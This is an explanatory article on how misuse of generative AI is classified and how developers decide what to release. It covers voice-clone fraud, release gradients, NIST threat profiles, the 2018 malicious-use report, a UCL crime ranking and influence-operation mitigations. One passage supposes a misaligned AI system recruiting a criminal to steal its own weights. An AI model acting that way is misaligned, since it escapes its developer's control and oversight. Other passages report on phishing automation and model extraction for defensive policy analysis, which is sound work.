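# Classifying the misuse of generative AI, and deciding what to publish

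## What a misuse taxonomy sorts, and what a developer can hold back

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio, video or computer code, and some people use them to do harm. Fraudsters clone voices, abusers make sexual images of people without their consent, and governments worry that the systems could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Researchers, companies and public bodies sort these uses into categories, and the resulting classifications are called misuse taxonomies. A widely cited 2018 report on the malicious use of AI is an early example. Developers, journals and governments draw on the categories when deciding whether to release a model or publish a result. The categories don't fit these decisions exactly, because most describe a harm, while a release decision is about a specific thing a developer could withhold, such as a set of model files.

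### Misuse, accidents and models acting on their own

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates misuse from malfunctions, where a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways, and from systemic risks, which come from wide deployment across society and the economy. Someone who uses AI to clone a voice and steal money is misusing it, whereas a bank's chatbot that gives a customer the wrong account number has malfunctioned, even if the customer loses just as much.

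In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) divide risks more finely. To group risks that call for similar countermeasures, they ask which party, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, it is the user. In what they call misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, nobody intends harm. Their example is an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They set aside a fourth group, structural risks, in which many people, organisations and systems interact badly and no single one is at fault. Ordinary testing helps a lot against mistakes but much less against hostile users, who will look for whatever the tests missed. Against them, the developer needs monitoring, limits on access and protection against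 theft. Shah and colleagues accept that the groups overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to steal its weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), which would be both misuse and misalignment.

Google DeepMind's definition of misuse also requires that the user act against the developer's wishes. The definition in NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency, has no such requirement. If a developer builds a tool for fraud and sells it to fraudsters, those customers are not misusing it under Google DeepMind's definition. That limit is reasonable for a company guarding its own models, but the broader definition works better for sorting harms in the world.

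A tool or finding is dual-use if it can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. A language model that corrects grammar and translates can also write phishing messages, and there is usually no clear boundary within the model between these abilities. Official uses of the term can be much narrower. The NIST draft defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Such a model counts as dual-use even if its developer has added safeguards. Many voice-cloning tools are probably too small and specialised to qualify, though NIST acknowledges that smaller models outside its scope can also do harm.

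### One fraud, six ways to file it

In early February 2025, fraudsters used an AI-generated copy of the voice of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, to ask wealthy business owners for money to ransom journalists supposedly held captive in the Middle East. According to Geo News' *Scammer defrauds Italian businessman of €1m using AI voice*, the callers posed as defence ministry officials and their calls appeared to come from government offices in Rome. Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former president of the football club Inter, made two transfers totalling almost €1 million, believing the Bank of Italy would repay him. Investigators traced the money to a Dutch account and froze it through international judicial cooperation (LaPresse, 2025). The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, lists Reuters' *Italian police freeze cash from AI-voice scam that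 targeted business leaders* (2025) under incident 927.

A taxonomy could file this event under any of six headings.

| Sorted by | Entry for this fraud | A decision the entry serves |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A suspected gang, with two foreign citizens under investigation | Police and prosecutors: whom to pursue, where, and on what charge |
| Tactic | Impersonation of a minister and his staff | A product team: which requests to refuse, such as copying a voice without the speaker's consent |
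| Goal | Money | A government: whether the case belongs with fraud investigators or counter-intelligence |
| Target | Owners of large Italian companies | Banks and business associations: whom to warn |
| Medium | Synthetic speech over the telephone | Detection researchers: what kind of signal to examine |
| Harm | Almost €1 million, later frozen | A legislator: what to forbid, and how heavily to punish it |

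The AI was almost incidental to the Milan prosecutors. They were considering a charge of forming an organised-crime group, according to ANSA's *Esselunga join Moratti, Minervini, Beretta in Crosetto case* (2025), and such a charge depends on who acted together. Three days later, ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025) described the two suspects only as foreign citizens. These details are of little use to a team that makes voice software. The team needs to know the tactic and the medium, because the same copied voice can serve quite different goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes criminals who use a victim's voice to authorise bank transfers or to get login details from system administrators.

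The choice of heading also changes the count. ANSA reported that four families or individuals had filed complaints by 10 February, and that only Moratti among them had paid. A database sorted by tactic could record four attempts, while one sorted by financial harm would record a single loss, or perhaps almost none once the police had frozen the money. Someone comparing voice fraud with, for example, fake investment sites could get a different ranking from each database, even if neither contained an error. "Target" is ambiguous too, since the fraudsters deceived Moratti but took Crosetto's voice and name. A legislator who wants to protect people from having their voices copied would count Crosetto as a victim, but a bank probably would not.

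This kind of fraud still occurs. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, Arshad (2026) reported a case that used the same medium and broadly the same tactic against a family. The suggested remedy was a safe word agreed in advance, which protects the target whatever software the caller has. Advice to listen more carefully would probably do little, because in one study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

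### What a developer can release or withhold

The maker of a voice model cannot work out from the six headings alone what to do differently, because that depends on what the maker has released. A publication norm is a shared expectation about what researchers and developers disclose, to whom and when. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide the options in the same way, into content, distribution and timing. AI researchers have strong norms of openness, but practice has never fully matched them. Few laboratories always publish systems that others can run, or enough detail for others to replicate the work easily, and the reasons are often practical or commercial.

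The things a developer can hold back are more varied than the phrase "releasing a model" suggests:

- the existence of a result
- the paper that explains the method
- the code for training or running the model
- the training data
- the weights
- hosted use, where people send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines
- findings made with the model, such as a flaw in someone else's software

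The effects of withholding depend on what is withheld. Training data and test results help outsiders judge a system's risks, so keeping them secret can make misuse harder to foresee. Code and training details help others rebuild the system, including people who want to adapt it for harm. Published findings can do damage even if no model is released. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) make this point in *How to design an AI ethics board*, where they give such a board oversight of publications as well as model releases. A company could sell access to a model and keep a dangerous finding secret, or publish the finding and withhold the model.

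*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, is the standard classification of how developers release a model and its components. It covers systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and arranges their release methods in six levels. The examples below reflect how each system was originally released. An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send requests to the model.

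| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement and selected samples | Google's Imagen | There is no access to withdraw |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Only the stages still to come, if earlier ones included weights |
| Hosted | Use through an app or website | Midjourney | Yes |
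| Cloud or API | Requests by code, sometimes with further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J | No |

Placing a model takes some judgement. Solaiman counts the language model BLOOM as fully open, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* places it one step below that because its licence restricts use. Solaiman treats gating, or admitting only selected users, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download. Gating a download is the weakest combination, because an approved user can pass the files on.

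The distinction that matters most for misuse is between offering a model through an API and releasing it for download. With an API, or any option above it in the table, a developer can watch for suspicious activity, close an account, or repair the model for everybody at once. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't recall it or make anyone install a fix. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which is a real obstacle for casual misusers, but a motivated person can find or keep a copy elsewhere. Even with a hosted service, the developer can only cut off future use, and people keep what they have already made, such as a cloned recording. Published papers and findings can't be recalled either, since readers of a retracted article still know what was in it.

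A developer can nearly always release more of a model later, but often cannot undo a release. This is a fairly strong argument for starting with reversible steps when the risk is unclear, and NIST suggests trying a model through an API before publishing its weights. Solaiman warns, however, that closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies and makes it harder for outside researchers to find faults. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) starts from the release gradient but criticises it for leaving each decision to the developer, and proposes that regulators run the tiers instead.

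The gradient also measures availability, which differs from what people can do with a model. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running it locally took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. That would put it beyond most lone fraudsters, unless they rented the machines. A closed model with a friendly chat window may be more useful to someone with no technical skill. But smaller models derived from DeepSeek's R1 could already run on a personal computer, so developers should not expect cost to remain a barrier.

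Computer security has long handled findings through coordinated disclosure. A person who discovers a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, the maker distributes a fix, and the finder then publishes the details, often on an agreed date so that the maker cannot delay indefinitely. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite this practice in answer to the objection that restriction is futile because someone else will release the same thing anyway. They argue that even a delay can help if defenders use the time. But coordinated disclosure assumes that someone can fix the flaw and get the fix to the people at risk. Hosted models often meet both conditions, and NIST advises developers to publish a policy on how outsiders should report weaknesses in a model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer may have a fix but no way to deliver it. Voice fraud is even less suited to this approach,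 because it exploits people's trust in a familiar voice, which no company can fix with a software update.

### What a category needs before it can guide a release

If the fraudsters who copied Crosetto's voice had used a hosted service, the company running it could have refused the request or closed the account after the first complaint. If they had instead run a downloaded model on their own computer, the only release decision that could have mattered was whether to publish the weights, possibly years earlier. The label "impersonation by cloned voice" fits both cases, so a developer can't use it to tell them apart.

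NIST asks developers to write a fuller description, called a threat profile, that names the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and how harm would follow. Developers should also break the task into steps and identify where the model helps, because a dangerous plan may depend mostly on materials or equipment that no model supplies. They should then compare the result with what the actor could do using existing tools. The harm that a release adds beyond that baseline is its marginal risk. NIST also recommends that red teams, the testers who try to misuse a system before criminals do, look for the lowest level of access on the gradient at which they succeed. If they need the weights to succeed, a hosted release may be acceptable even when offering the model for download is not.

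The entry for the actor is often the weakest. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers implicit or describe them inconsistently. Zhang proposes that they specify six attributes before testing starts: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A test in which novices fail is weak evidence about what a well-funded state programme could do, and a developer that releases open weights on that evidence cannot recall them. Filling in the profile does not make it reliable, since, as NIST acknowledges, testers may be unable to reproduce a real attacker's time, expertise or equipment. Still, with a profile, a developer can replace a label such as "fraud" or "cyberattack" with questions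 it can investigate before release: who would cause the harm, which component they would use, and whether withholding that component would stop them.

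## The 2018 report on the malicious use of AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) set out how people might use AI to do harm and what researchers and governments could do about it. Others had written about particular dangers, such as autonomous weapons, but the authors thought that nobody had yet analysed AI and malicious intent comprehensively. Hundreds of news outlets covered the report, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's page on it. Nobody had yet carried out most of the threats it classified, so the authors had to rely on expert judgement. Eight years later, the quality of that judgement can now be checked.

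### From a workshop to a report

In February 2017, Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford. The participant list names 36 people from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and smaller groups then discussed threats and possible defences. Some of the participants met again on the second day and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft from the workshop notes and further research, and sent it to the participants and other experts for comment. The published version has 26 authors from 14 institutions, including ten people who are not on the participant list.

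This was a fairly informal way to collect expert judgement. The vote was about countermeasures, so the report doesn't rank the threats, and it gives no probabilities for its scenarios. The workshop also ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so a reader can't tell whether a claim about drones came from a drone specialist. The authors say they still disagreed about a lot. The report's unifying argument is that general properties of AI make certain kinds of attack likely.

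### Six properties, three changes, three domains

Brundage and colleagues start from six properties of AI. It is dual-use. AI systems are often efficient and scalable; a trained system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. They can exceed human ability. They let people act anonymously and at a psychological distance from their victims. New methods spread quickly because researchers often publish code with their papers. AI systems also have weaknesses, such as misreading a stop sign after someone alters a few pixels of the image.

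*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* derives three changes from these properties. First, existing threats expand, because cheap and widely available systems let more people attack, let them attack more often, and make more targets worth attacking. People may also be more willing to attack if they expect to escape detection and never see the victim. Second, new threats appear, either because AI does something no human team could, such as choosing the flight path of every drone in a swarm, or because the target itself relies on AI that an attacker can fool. Third, the typical attack becomes more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

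Much of the argument about the character of threats depends on a trade-off between scale and effectiveness. Ordinary phishing sends the same fraudulent message to huge numbers of people and makes money despite a very low success rate. Spear phishing uses personal details to tailor a message to one target. It works much better, but somebody has to research each victim. If software can do the research and the writing, an attacker can send tailored messages to many people.

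The report then considers three domains. Digital security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. Physical security concerns attacks on people and infrastructure. Political security concerns a society's ability to hold free and truthful debates and to make policy legitimately. Pairing each domain with each of the three changes gives nine cells, filled here with examples from the report.

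| Domain | Existing threats expand | New threats appear | Attacks change character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Spear phishing with less labour per victim | Imitation of a particular person's voice | Tailored attacks on a mass scale |
| Physical | Drone attacks by smaller groups | Swarms too large for people to steer | Killing chosen members of a crowd from far away |
| Political | Cheaper surveillance and propaganda | Analysis of moods and beliefs from available data | Messages aimed at the people most susceptible to them |

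The report acknowledges that its domains overlap. For instance, someone could hack a vehicle to injure its passengers for a political purpose.

The report illustrates its domains with short stories. In the story about the digital domain, an administrator called Jackie manages a security robot that its manufacturer guarantees to be hack-proof. An AI system has worked out from her online profile that she likes model trains, and she responds to an advert for a train set. The brochure she opens carries malware, which steals her password when she next logs in to the robot's controls. AI is used only to identify her interest in trains, and a hired freelancer writes the malicious code.

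The physical scenario is written as an incident report. Someone has hidden a bomb in a commercial cleaning robot, which joins identical robots at a ministry in Berlin until it recognises the finance minister. The bomb kills the minister, and investigators can trace the robot only as far as a cash sale in a shop. In *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, Cussins (2018) treated this scenario as a reason to consider a register of robots. Cussins was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had helped to fund the 2018 report.

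In the political scenario, the state misuses AI. Avinash, who is angry about corruption, writes long complaints online and orders materials for a protest sign, along with some smoke bombs. A police officer comes to his workplace because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him, and dismisses his objections by citing its 99.9% accuracy. This scenario complicates a strategy of working with governments to prevent misuse, and the authors concede that stopping authoritarian states from making full use of AI looks even harder than protecting debate in democracies.

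### The recommendations and the questions about openness

The four main recommendations are deliberately general:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate malicious uses.
- AI researchers should take dual use seriously, let it influence what they work on, and contact the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application.
- The field should import good practice from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security.
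- A wider range of people should take part in the discussion, including civil society, businesses and the general public.

The first two recommendations respond to a worry raised at the workshop about two problems that make each other worse. Legislators who don't understand the technology may write bad rules, and researchers may avoid the whole subject because they fear for the field's reputation and funding.

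The report's research agenda on openness bears most directly on release decisions, and it consists mainly of questions. Researchers who withheld results at the time usually did so to protect intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues ask whether security could sometimes be a reason as well.

The report raises the possibility of assessing a result's risks before publication. It treats openness as a scale that runs from a vague description, through pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), to source code, trained models and tutorials. The more a researcher shares, the less skill and computing power other people need to reproduce the capability, whatever their purpose. The report's example of a capability that may be too risky to publish in full is imitating a particular person's voice, which the company Lyrebird was reportedly about to offer as a service. The fraudsters who impersonated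 Guido Crosetto seven years later had that capability.

The report also discusses "central access licensing", which is close to what Solaiman's gradient calls hosted or API access. A provider can forbid malicious use in its terms and limit how fast anyone can use the service, which would make mass phishing less economical. The report warns that users might copy a model's abilities by sending it many queries, and that central control concentrates power, which some workshop participants considered the biggest threat from AI. Copying has since become a practical problem. PC Gamer's *Google has published a list of ways AI is currently being used* describes a case Google reported in February 2026, in which someone used more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce the reasoning abilities of its Gemini model.

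Selective sharing falls between full publication and central access. Researchers could give a tool that finds software flaws only to organisations with good security, or to those that agree to inspections. Companies already share information about cyberattacks through similar arrangements. If the recipients found no harm in wider release, the researchers would publish the tool.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" draws precedents from biotechnology, chemistry, nuclear technology and cryptography. The encouraging precedent is a 1975 conference at Asilomar, where scientists promoted a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA and began work on ways to contain the organisms. The report is discouraged by export controls on cryptography, which resembles AI in that it consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and have many legitimate uses. It argues that AI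 policy should avoid such controls or adopt them very cautiously. It also presents the dispute among biologists over making organisms more dangerous in order to study them as a model of the debate that AI needs.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also warns against too much secrecy. It says that "[c]oncerns about misuse should not be used as an excuse" to restrict openness more than necessary, for instance when the real motive is commercial competition. It adds that anyone who restricts publication should give their reasons publicly so that others can evaluate them. This rule is sensible but probably weak, because a company can offer a plausible safety reason whatever its motives, and outsiders will struggle to check it without access to what the company has withheld. OpenAI, where three of the report's authors worked, ran into this difficulty a year later with GPT-2.

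### How the forecasts have held up

The report covers only technologies that existed in 2018 or were plausible within five years, so until about early 2023. This window limited the report's scope more than it dated any predictions, and the report warns that some of its scenarios might still be technically impossible by then. The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* described the report more firmly, as forecasting rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse over the next decade, and quoted one co-author on what the world could look like in "five to ten years". Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is a fair test of that longer timetable, but it gives the report extra years beyond its own five-year window.

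Automated spear phishing is the clearest success. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, only of demonstrations by security researchers. In one of these, Seymour and Tully at ZeroFox built a system that wrote tweets tailored to each recipient's interests. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) puts the system's click rate at between 30% and 66%. It also notes that when other researchers modelled AI phishing in 2022, it matched human experts, at 30%, only under their optimistic assumptions about AI.

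*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of email on 101 volunteers. The researchers' tool searched the web for information about a target, compiled a profile and used it to write a message. The fully automated emails got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same as emails by human experts, while an ordinary phishing email got 12%. Studies a year earlier had found that AI needed human help to match the experts, so this forecast came true a little after the five-year horizon.

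The tie with the experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because each group had only about 25 people and the experts wrote a single email for their whole group, whereas the AI tailored every message. The volunteers had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and were expecting targeted marketing emails, which probably made them easier to deceive than strangers. The study is more helpful on cost, the main subject of the 2018 argument. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. There is also some evidence that tailoring is what makes the emails effective. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers rated 35 AI-written emails, and the more personalised ones tended to arouse less suspicion (a rank correlation of −0.49, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

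It is harder to say how much criminals use such tools. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, put the share of phishing emails "using AI to some extent" at over 80% between September 2024 and February 2025, as quoted in Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report*. That could include anything from a fully automated campaign to a corrected typo. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* is more specific. It found that attackers were working more productively in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development, and PC Gamer quotes its description of "hyper-personalized, culturally nuanced lures". The 2018 report had predicted that attackers might no longer need to speak their targets' language, and these lures appear to be an example.

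"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Heiding and colleagues used AI to detect phishing, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails without a false alarm. However, the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so it gives little evidence of how often such a filter would block real messages. Despite this result, the researchers concluded that AI raises attackers' incentives far more than it helps defenders.

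Attackers seem to have taken longer to adopt the automated discovery of software flaws. In May 2026, according to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the company identified for the first time an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had produced. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks that finding it first may have prevented this. The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers' use of generative models as "industrial-scale", though Google sells security services and has some interest in strong language. Earlier cases could well have gone unnoticed, since, as the 2018 report points out, it is often hard to tell from a successful attack whether AI or a person did the work.

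In the report's scenario, large companies benefit first from automated flaw-finding. Criminals adopt the method a year or two later and use it to hold older phones, laptops and household devices to ransom. This order is plausible because large companies can repair their systems quickly and owners of old devices often can't repair theirs at all.

The 2018 report was right about the technology for fabricating audio and video of politicians. It said that authentication still had an edge over forgery. That edge has since gone for voices, because listeners now usually mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker. But much of the use has been outside politics. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reported that voice phishing and AI-generated deepfakes were increasingly used in 2025 to deceive organisations' staff, and the Crosetto fraudsters copied a politician's voice to get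 money. The report's deeper concern was that people would stop accepting recordings as proof, and that politicians could dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Finding out whether that has happened would take evidence of how people react to real recordings, not a count of forgeries.

The forecasts about drones and surveillance are harder to check, partly because Google's analysts and the FBI's internet crime centre document what happens online and wouldn't log a drone strike or a police force's use of facial recognition. The forecasts were also imprecise. Islamic State and Hamas had already attacked with drones that didn't use AI, so later drone attacks don't by themselves confirm the forecasts. The report's distinctive claim was that autonomy would let individuals and small groups do damage that once took a larger force. Small drones have since become a main weapon of the war in Ukraine, but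 there they are used by armies and supplied by factories, not by individuals or small groups.

The report also predicted that AI would make it affordable for authoritarian states to analyse the surveillance data they already collect. It gave no cost or scale against which to test this forecast, and governments that run such systems have little reason to publish figures. Neither forecast looks wrong, but both were too imprecise to earn much credit.

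### Fraud and sexual imagery

The FBI's internet crime report for 2025 was the first in the series' nearly 25 years to include a section on AI. The FBI received 22,364 AI-linked complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports over a million complaints in all, so AI-linked cases made up roughly 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The true shares may be higher, since victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-linked losses, or about 70%, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

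Investment scams hardly fit the 2018 framework. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists them as the costliest type of crime in 2025, at $8.6 billion, including cases with and without AI. Business email compromise, which is much closer to the report's idea of spear phishing, came second at $3 billion. The victim of an investment scam sends the money willingly, so nobody has to break into a computer. Nobody suffers physical harm, and public debate is unaffected. The report discusses attackers who want money, including ransomware gangs and hackers who estimate how much a victim could pay. But it treats fraud as something hackers do and never analyses it separately. It mentions Ponzi schemes only in a comparison with fake news.

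The report covers sexual imagery in one paragraph, under the heading of media platforms in the section on political security. In late 2017, Reddit users had begun posting "deepfakes", many of them pornographic videos with somebody else's face swapped in. The report treats these videos as an early sign that people may no longer be able to believe what they see, and the crackdown by Reddit and other sites as evidence that platforms can slow the spread of a technique. Both points are reasonable, but the paragraph contains nothing about the people whose faces were in the videos.

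The report's definition of malicious use was broad enough to avoid this omission. It covers practices intended to compromise the security of "individuals, groups, or a society", which could easily include making a fake sexual video of a classmate. The domains were narrower, and they match the expertise in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism that the authors say they brought together for the workshop. An analyst working through the domains would look for harm to a computer system, a body or a political process, and could miss harm to a person's savings or dignity.

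The choice of domains also influenced the remedies the report suggests. One is to certify that images and videos are authentic, which would help a voter who wonders whether a politician really made a speech. Certification would not have helped the people in the Reddit videos, because the makers had clearly labelled those videos as fake.

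## How experts rank threats: a crime workshop and an influence-operations workshop

The 2018 report on malicious use sorted threats without ranking them. A workshop at University College London (UCL) in February 2019 did rank threats, and *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) gives the ranking and the scoring rule, so readers can work out what would change the order. A second workshop, in October 2021, considered how language models could change propaganda. Its organisers went into much more detail about what developers could do about the threat, including when they release a model, but did not produce a ranking.

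### Sorting crimes on a grid

The UCL workshop lasted two days and had 31 delegates, most of them based in Britain. Fourteen were academics, ten came from public bodies such as the National Crime Agency, and seven worked for companies in fields such as AI, finance and retail. The organisers had already gathered possible crimes from research papers and news reports, and from fiction and popular culture, which they took as a sign of what people were worried about. Delegates could add their own. The list could include acts that weren't yet illegal and crimes up to 15 years in the future, compared with five in the 2018 report.

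Delegates worked in groups of four to six and rated the crimes on four criteria:

- harm to victims or to society
- criminal profit, which covers any criminal aim, including terror
- achievability, given the technology, data and engineering the crime needs
- difficulty of defeat, meaning how hard it is to prevent the crime, detect it or make it unprofitable

They judged each criterion separately, so they rated harm as if the crime had succeeded, however unlikely that was.

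The groups used a simple form of Q-sorting, a method in which people must spread items along a bell-shaped curve. Each group had one grid per criterion, with 16 squares in seven columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Members wrote the crimes on sticky notes and moved them around until they agreed. The method saves time because nobody has to settle the exact order of the crimes in the middle. But the grid records only relative positions, so a group that found every crime trivial could have filled it in the same way as a group that found them all catastrophic.

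The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same and averaged the groups' scores. They then rescaled each criterion so that the average crime scored zero, and combined the four:

severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second for how bad it would be. Because the rule takes the smaller sum, a crime ranks high only if both sums are high.

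| Concern | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation; driverless vehicles as weapons; tailored phishing; disrupting AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-written fake news |
| Medium | Military robots; fraudulent "AI" products; poisoning of training data; learning-based cyberattacks; attack drones; locking people out of online services; tricking face recognition; market manipulation |
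| Low | Exploiting biased algorithms; burglar robots; evading AI detection; fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking; forged art and music |

Impersonation came first overall and scored high on all four criteria. The abstract gives eighteen categories, but the article describes twenty. Greatrix (2020) also counted twenty in *AI enabled future crime*, a summary for the Police Foundation.

### How the weights move a crime

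Delegates thought that attacks with driverless vehicles would be highly achievable, very harmful and moderately profitable, with terror counting as the profit. They thought the attacks would be fairly easy to defeat, because the barriers that stop ordinary vehicles would stop these too. Invented scores that fit this description are +1.5 for achievability, +1.5 for harm, +0.5 for profit and −1 for difficulty of defeat. The likelihood sum is 0.5 and the impact sum is 2, so the severity is 0.5.

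If difficulty of defeat counted double, the likelihood sum would fall to −0.5 and the crime would probably drop into the middle band. If it didn't count at all, the severity would be 1.5. The order would change even though the delegates' scores stayed the same. Raising the harm score would not change the severity, because impact is already the larger of the two sums.

*AI-enabled future crime* charts harm and profit against difficulty of defeat, and suggests that crimes that are harmful but easy to defeat may be the best targets for intervention. On that view, the low difficulty score that makes vehicle attacks less worrying is a reason to spend money on preventing them first. Caldwell and colleagues concede that they didn't know how to weight the criteria, and they call the result only broadly indicative.

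The definition of a criterion can matter more than its weight. AI-assisted stalking, which the organisers took to include domestic abuse and coercive relationships, ranked in the bottom band and scored low for harm. Caldwell and colleagues accept that these crimes are extremely damaging, but delegates marked them down because each one targets a single person and they saw no way to commit such crimes on a large scale. If harm had meant harm to the worst-affected victim, stalking would have scored much higher, and fake reviews would have stayed near the bottom.

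Part of the ranking has held up well. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes a substantial acceleration in AI-enabled crime, which is clearest in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and child sexual abuse material. The workshop put tailored phishing in its top band, and its impersonation category covers some of the fraud. But none of the twenty categories is about sexual images, a gap the 2018 report shares. The workshop's 15-year period runs until 2034, so it's too early to say the workshop was wrong about crimes that haven't become common.

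### Sorting propaganda by actors, behaviour and content

The second workshop was part of a year-long collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The organisers circulated a white paper and then met for two days with 30 experts on disinformation and machine learning. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) drew on the discussion and months of further research to write *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They name 23 participants but say the report isn't a consensus, so its judgements belong to the six authors.

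They define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience, though the message itself may be true. To sort the possible effects of language models, they used a scheme from the disinformation researcher Camille François, which separates actors, behaviour and content. This is useful because a campaign can be deceptive in one respect and genuine in the others, as when real activists use automated accounts to make their group look larger.

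The main change for actors is that campaigns cost less when a model writes the text. More people can then afford one, and firms that sell propaganda services gain an advantage. Many of those firms also do ordinary marketing, so they would probably pass a developer's customer checks. Behaviour changes as campaigns grow larger, test messages on several platforms or use chatbots to argue with people one at a time. Content could become more convincing when the propagandist doesn't know the target's language or culture well. It could also become harder to detect, since investigators often uncover a campaign by noticing the same text copied across many accounts.

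Much of the evidence came from demonstrations. In 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on healthcare in Idaho, and volunteers couldn't tell them from comments by people. In another experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3. On some topics legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often, and on others there was no detectable difference. These results show that a propagandist could use a language model, but they are little help in estimating how many would.

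Goldstein and colleagues are highly confident that language models will be useful for influence operations, but they say it is unclear what form this will take, and they list what they don't know. One unknown was when easy-to-use tools for generating text would reach the public, though ChatGPT had come out a few weeks before their report.

### Four places to intervene

The authors then ask what a propagandist needs to succeed with a language model, and treat each need as a place to intervene.

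| Stage | What the propagandist needs | Options that involve developers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model design and construction | A model that writes realistic text | Make outputs easier to detect or more factual | Propagandists can move to another developer's model |
| Model access | Reliable use of the model | Restrict use, adopt new norms for release, prevent theft | Strict developers lose customers, and public models remain available |
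| Content dissemination | A way to spread the text | Help platforms trace posts back to a model, attach records of origin | Encrypted channels and unwilling platforms |
| Belief formation | An audience that believes it | Build tools that help readers check claims | The tools may be biased, or people may rely on them too much |

At the design stage, the most reliable option is not to build large language models at all, which Goldstein and colleagues considered extremely unlikely. Most of the choices about release come under access. For a hosted model, a developer could:

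- ask customers to state their purpose, and cut them off if they depart from it
- forbid customers from building applications that pass other people's text to the model
- admit only trusted institutions
- cap each user's output, or review accounts that make unusually many requests
- block certain kinds of request

They mention release norms such as staged release, a safety review before publication, agreed ways to weigh the risks of open-sourcing a model, and a channel for the public to report misuse. They don't say which the field should adopt.

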